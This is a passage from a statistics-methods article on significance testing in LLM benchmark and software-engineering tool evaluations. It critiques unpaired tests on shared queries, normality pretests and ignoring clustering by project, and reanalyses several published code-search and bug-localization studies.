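Official guidance is less specific. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises a power analysis when choosing a benchmark but leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope. NIST, the US standards institute, asks evaluators in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* to state whether a result concerns only the questions in the benchmark or the wider population of similar questions. In its tests of 22 models, some pairs differed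 significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses sample-size planning to check published rankings. It divides the number of questions in a benchmark by the number needed for 80% power, and calls a ranking unresolved if the ratio is below 1. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 pairwise rankings were unresolved. Four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the MMLU-Pro top ten were also unresolved, despite the benchmark's 12,032 questions. When the calculation uses the observed gap as δ, a ratio of 1 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005, so an unresolved pair can still be significant at 0.05.

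## How software-engineering studies use these tests

Software engineers often run two tools on the same items, so their results are usually paired. Four kinds of experiment are common.

| Experiment | The query | What each tool returns | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code search | A programming question | A ranked list of code fragments | Reciprocal rank, success in the top ten |
| Bug localization | A bug report | A ranked list of files that may contain the bug | Reciprocal rank, average precision |
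| Defect prediction | A file or module | A guess at whether it contains a bug | Precision, recall, F1 |
| Code generation | A programming task | A program | 1 if it passes the tests, otherwise 0 |

Most of these scores have a value for each query. *Opportunities and Challenges in Code Search Tools* (2020) lists mean reciprocal rank and success rate among its measures. Both are averages over queries, so an analyst who can report them already has the data for a paired test. F1 is an exception because it combines precision and recall over a whole set of files, so no single file has an F1. The analyst can still run a permutation test by swapping the two tools' predictions on randomly chosen files and recalculating both F1 values each time.

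### How often studies run a test

*Learning Software Bug Reports* (Long, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 204 studies that applied machine learning to bug reports. It reports in its results section that 128 of the studies, or 63%, ran no statistical test, but gives 59.8% in its discussion, which would be 122 studies. The counts for individual tests add up to 81, which fits the 63% figure slightly better, since 59.8% would mean that 82 studies ran at least one test. The review counted effect sizes separately and found them missing from more than 90% of studies. The Wilcoxon test was the most common test, with 30 studies, followed by the Mann-Whitney test and the t-test with 19 each.

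Older surveys of the wider field found similar results. For *Evolution of statistical analysis in empirical software engineering research* (2017), De Oliveira Neto, Torkar and colleagues read the 2015 issues of five leading journals and found that 161 of 313 empirical papers (51%) used statistical methods beyond descriptive statistics. The share ranged from 46% to 73% across the journals. They also searched 5,196 papers from 2001 to 2015 automatically, and list failure to correct for multiple tests among the field's pitfalls. For *Bayesian Data Analysis in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2018), Furia, Feldt and Torkar checked 24 empirical papers from a top conference and found significance tests in six.

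Ortin (2026) writes in *SafeLLM4SE* that studies of tools built on language models usually report a single run, an average, the best of several runs, or pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Ortin does not count how many studies test their results statistically.

Sirres and colleagues wrote that expanding queries "significantly improves the search quality" of GitSearch, but they didn't run a test. On their 20 questions, the top result was relevant for 17 with expansion and for 4 without it. They don't say which questions these were, so the exact McNemar p-value can't be calculated. It must lie between 0.0002 and 0.004, though, so the claim holds. They also compared GitSearch with OpenHub, another code search engine, whose top result was relevant for 60% of the questions. If that means 12 of the 20, the smallest possible p-value for this comparison is 0.0625,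 which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

### Unpaired tests on the same queries

The Mann-Whitney test ranks all the scores from both systems together and checks whether one system's ranks tend to be higher. Like the KS test, it assumes independent samples, so its p-values are usually too large when the systems share queries.

Real code-search results show the size of the effect. *CodeMatcher* (2020) reports the rank of the first relevant result in the top ten for four search engines on 50 popular Java questions. If a question with no relevant result in the top ten scores 0, the CodeMatcher engine has a mean reciprocal rank of 0.68, against 0.38 for an older engine, CodeHow. CodeMatcher does better than CodeHow on 23 questions, worse on 7 and the same on 20. Five tests on these scores give the following p-values.

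| Test | Uses the pairing | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | yes | 0.00007 |
| Wilcoxon | yes | 0.0003 |
| Unpaired t-test | no | 0.0007 |
| Mann-Whitney | no | 0.002 |
| KS | no | 0.006 |

CodeMatcher's lead is large enough to be statistically significant under any of these tests. But because the two engines' scores have a correlation of 0.35, an unpaired t-test would need about 54% more questions than a paired one to estimate the lead as precisely. If the lead were smaller, that difference in precision could easily determine whether the result is significant.

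It is hard to say how often researchers make this mistake. *A Systematic Review of Automated Query Reformulations in Source Code Search* (2021) lists both the Mann-Whitney and the Wilcoxon test among the tests used in the field. Long and colleagues do not say how many of their 19 Mann-Whitney studies compared tools on the same bug reports. There seems to be no clear published case of a two-sample KS test on shared queries in code search or bug localization. De Oliveira Neto and colleagues mention the KS test only as a check for normality.

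The same mistake occurs with effect sizes. *Improving IR-based Bug Localization with Semantics-Driven Query Reduction* (2025) uses the Wilcoxon test on paired scores but reports Cliff's delta beside it. Cliff's delta compares every score from one system with every score from the other. It equals the share of comparisons the first system wins minus the share it loses. In the earlier example where System B won all ten queries by a small amount, Cliff's delta is only 0.10, while the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation is 1. Cliff's delta was the most common effect size in the review by Long and colleagues.

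Unpaired tests are appropriate for some studies in this field. Chen, Gong and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Can Lie*, compared tuners, programs that search for the settings that make a database or compiler run fastest. They ran each tuner 30 times on each software system, because its result depends on random choices, and compared the runs with the unpaired Mann-Whitney test. Run 7 of one tuner has no connection with run 7 of another unless they share a random seed or starting measurements, in which case a paired test would be better.

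When runs are independent, the Mann-Whitney test loses no power by being unpaired, because there are no pairs to use. With normally distributed results, it needs only about 5% more runs than the t-test. Chen and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic here when they warn that the test has weak power because it is unpaired. The conclusion applies to one software system at a time, however many runs there are.

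### "Non-parametric" does not mean "assumption-free"

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test assumes that the differences are symmetrically distributed. It therefore does not meet the definition of nonparametric statistics that De Oliveira Neto and colleagues give in a footnote, which is that they make "no assumptions about any probability distribution".

*Query Expansion Based on Crowd Knowledge for Code Search* (2017) measured the precision and nDCG of three search algorithms before and after expanding the queries, ran two-sided Wilcoxon tests and concluded that the *mean* values differed significantly. The test is appropriate for paired data like these, but it supports a claim about means only if the differences are close to symmetric. *An Extensive Study on Smell-Aware Bug Localization* (2021) likewise tests differences in mean average precision by running the Wilcoxon test on the average precision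 of each bug report. In both studies, a paired t-test on the same scores would test the difference in means directly.

Many researchers use a normality test to choose between the Wilcoxon test and the t-test. If it rejects normality, they use the Wilcoxon test, and otherwise the t-test. De Oliveira Neto and colleagues found that more papers reported normality tests after 2011, and Long and colleagues say that the t-test requires a normality test.

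Using a normality test to choose between the t-test and the Wilcoxon test works badly in both small and large samples. In small samples, a normality test has little power, so it often misses skewness that can seriously distort the t-test's results. In large samples, it detects departures from normality that hardly affect the t-test. Long and colleagues themselves note that the Shapiro-Wilk test, a common choice, tends to reject normality too readily in larger samples. If normality is rejected because the differences are skewed, the analyst switches to the Wilcoxon test, which skewness affects much more than the t-test in large samples. It is better to choose the test in advance, based on the claim being tested, and to check for problems with a histogram of the differences.

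*Noisy Issues, Noisy Results* (2026) uses a different kind of pretest. The study examines how removing issues wrongly labelled as bugs changes bug-localization results. The cleaned test set is a subset of the original, so genuine bug reports appear in both sets and mislabelled issues only in the original. Neither the Wilcoxon nor the Mann-Whitney test fits such partly overlapping data, according to the study, which uses a test of equal variances to help choose an alternative.

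There may be a simpler solution. If cleaning the test set doesn't change the tool or its training data, each genuine report gets the same score both times. The change in the average is then

share of mislabelled issues × (average for genuine reports − average for mislabelled issues)

The question is whether the tool does better on genuine reports than on mislabelled issues. These are two separate groups, so Welch's t-test can compare them, and it needs no pretest because it doesn't assume equal variances. In its other main comparison, the study cleans the training data but keeps the same test reports. It compares the reciprocal rank of each report using the Wilcoxon test, which accounts for the pairing.

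### Results and runs counted as queries

When a search engine returns ten results for one query, their quality is correlated, because if the engine misinterprets the query, most of them will be poor. Treating the ten results as independent observations makes the standard error and the p-value too small.

In *Portfolio*, McMillan, Poshyvanyk and colleagues (2011) asked 49 programmers to search for code with three engines and rate the results from 1 to 4. They collected 4,135 ratings from 590 queries. A one-way analysis of variance, which extends the unpaired t-test to three or more groups, gave a p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰⁸. McMillan and colleagues justify the test by arguing that, with more than 30 participants, the central limit theorem lets them assume a normally distributed population. But the theorem does not make the population normal or make ratings from the same query independent.

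Their main conclusion is still safe. Counting each query once, Portfolio's average precision was 0.65 and that of its closest rival, Koders, was 0.49, a gap of about 5.5 standard errors. (This still ignores the fact that each programmer wrote several queries.)

The unit of analysis matters more in a related study. In *Exemplar*, McMillan, Grechanik and colleagues compared two versions of a search engine for whole applications, one of which also used the flow of data between function calls to rank its results. They report that users found the results from the version without data flow more relevant, with average ratings of 2.47 and 2.35 and a p-value below 0.0001, based on 1,273 ratings per version. For precision and nDCG, which have one value for each of 76 sets of results, the p-values were 0.79 and 0.71.

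The study compared the ratings with a paired t-test, but each participant used the two versions on different tasks, so a rating of one version has no natural partner among the ratings of the other. The reported correlation between the "pairs" is 0.01, so pairing removed almost no noise. The published means and variances also imply a p-value of about 0.006, not below 0.0001. With about 17 ratings in each set, even a correlation of 0.1 between ratings in the same set would raise the p-value to about 0.09, by the formula in the next subsection. The study gives little reason to prefer either version.

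The *Portfolio* study also contains a well-designed comparison, in which each query counts once and only the order of the results changes. McMillan and colleagues reran 181 queries without PageRank, one part of the ranking method, and calculated nDCG for both orders. The average was 0.50 with PageRank and 0.34 without it, and a paired t-test gave t = 10.6. However, the programmers had rated the results in the PageRank order, so they may have judged the ones near the top more generously.

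Repeated runs of a language model cause similar trouble when the analyst enters each run of a task as a separate query. The problem is subtler when the analyst treats each complete run of the benchmark as one observation. Suppose two models differ by 2 percentage points on HumanEval's 164 problems, and each model's success rate has a standard deviation of 2 points from run to run. After 100 runs of each, the difference is about seven standard errors from zero. But if the per-problem differences, averaged over runs, have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error across problems is also about 2 points, and the lead could easily disappear on a new set of problems, no matter how many times the models were run on the original set.

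Ortin recommends repeating runs until the confidence interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. This saves money and measures a model's consistency well, but when the observations are complete runs, the interval applies only to the problems tested. Ortin's hypothetical HumanEval example also exaggerates the noise, giving three models standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.34 between runs. HumanEval has 164 problems, so if a model's successes on different problems are independent within a run, the standard deviation of its success rate cannot exceed 0.5/√164, or about 0.039.

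Nearly half of the bug-report studies used cross-validation, which has a related weakness. In the ten-fold version, the researcher splits the data into ten parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other nine. Any two training sets share eight of their nine parts, so the ten scores are not independent, and a t-test or Wilcoxon test on them tends to reject the null hypothesis too often.

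### Many queries from one project

Bug reports from one project share a programming language, a naming style and often the same authors. If a new tool suits that project, it will probably do better on many of its reports. Let ρ be the correlation between the per-query differences of two reports from the same project, and m the number of reports per project. The variance of the average difference is then larger than it would be for independent reports by a factor of

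1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of reports by this factor gives the effective sample size.

*Improving IR-based Bug Localization with Semantics-Driven Query Reduction* compared its tool, IQLoc, with several others on 1,501 bug reports from 42 software systems, or about 36 per system. One-sided Wilcoxon tests on precision at 10 gave p-values between 0.0061 and 0.0228. The table shows roughly how the smallest and largest of these would change for different values of ρ, assuming a normal test statistic and systems of equal size.

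| ρ | Factor | Effective number of reports | Smallest p-value | Largest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,501 | 0.006 | 0.023 |
| 0.01 | 1.35 | 1,112 | 0.016 | 0.043 |
| 0.05 | 2.75 | 546 | 0.065 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 4.5 | 334 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

A correlation of 0.05 is too small to see in a scatter plot, but it would make all of these results non-significant. It would also raise the false-positive rate of a two-sided test from 5% to about 24%. The true ρ for IQLoc could be lower than 0.05, because pairing already removes whatever makes a project hard for both tools and leaves only differences in how well the tools suit each project. Anyone with the per-report scores could estimate ρ.

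The simplest remedy is to average the differences within each project and run a paired t-test on the 42 averages. This gives every project equal weight, so it tests a slightly different average from the one over reports. To keep the average over reports, the analyst can use a permutation test that flips the signs of all of a project's differences together. This test needs at least six projects to reach significance at 0.05.

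### Mixed and Bayesian models

Averaging within projects discards information about how the projects differ. A mixed model keeps it by giving each project its own term:

d = μ + u + e

Here μ is the average lead over all projects, u is one project's lead minus μ, and e is the remaining variation between reports. If u has variance τ² and e has variance σ², then ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The model estimates each project's lead as a weighted average of the project's own mean and the overall mean, a method called partial pooling. For a project with m reports, the project's own mean has a weight of m/(m + σ²/τ²). With ρ = 0.05, σ²/τ² is 19, so that weight is 65% for a project with 36 reports and only 21% for one with five. According to de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, Ernst used a Bayesian version of partial pooling to compare projects while preserving what is particular to each.

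Mixed models are most useful when averaging cannot produce a single list of independent differences. In *Searching a Database of Source Codes Using Contextualized Code Search* (2020), 13 volunteers rated the results of four search methods on 15 problems. Two ratings can be related because they come from the same volunteer or concern the same problem. The study therefore used its own bootstrap test instead of a t-test. A mixed model with one term for volunteers and another for problems would be an alternative. Averaging over the volunteers would leave 15 differences for a paired t-test, but the test's conclusion would apply only to those 13 people.

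Furia and colleagues argue for going further and using Bayesian analysis. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes what is plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. From the posterior, researchers can calculate things that a p-value doesn't give them, such as how likely it is that System B leads by at least 0.05. Furia and colleagues reanalysed two published studies, one on debugging with automatically generated tests and one on the speed of programming languages. In the second, the original tests had given inconclusive or counterintuitive results for some pairs of languages. The Bayesian model gave more coherent results, including estimates of how much faster one language was than another. The approach was still rare at the time, and they found no Bayesian analysis in the 24 conference papers or in the 105 papers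 that a specialist journal published in 2018.

The best argument for simple tests is that other people can check them. A reader can recompute an exact McNemar test from two counts, or a Wilcoxon test from a published table of ranks like CodeMatcher's. A mixed or Bayesian model requires more decisions, such as which distribution suits reciprocal ranks that pile up at 0 and 1. A reader needs the code to see whether those decisions affected the result. With only three or four projects, τ² is hard to estimate from the data, and a Bayesian estimate depends heavily on the prior. Furia and colleagues acknowledge that standard tests are simple and ready-made, and that they can give results close to the Bayesian ones when properly applied.

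For two tools and one score per query, a paired test is usually enough, run on project averages if the queries are grouped by project. A statistical model is worth the extra work when the grouping is more complicated or when the differences between projects are themselves of interest. The model has to include the grouping, because a Bayesian model that treated IQLoc's 1,501 reports as independent would overstate the evidence as much as the Wilcoxon test does.
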